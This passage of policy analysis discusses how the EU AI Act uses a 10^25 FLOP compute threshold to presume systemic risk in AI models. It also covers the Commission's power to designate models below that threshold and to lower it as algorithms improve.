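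The EU's law comes closest to departing from a pure compute threshold. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, but the developer may argue that it doesn't. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria that include benchmark results, the model's autonomy and its number of users. Compute thus serves as an easy-to-apply first filter, and regulators can then consider performance directly, without converting it into FLOP.

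The Act also lets the Commission change the threshold, and names algorithmic improvements as a reason to do so. The Commission could use this power to lower the threshold as methods improve, based on published estimates of how quickly the compute needed for a given capability is falling. Those estimates are rough, but an error would shift the threshold equally for every developer, and no company would have to reveal its reference curve.
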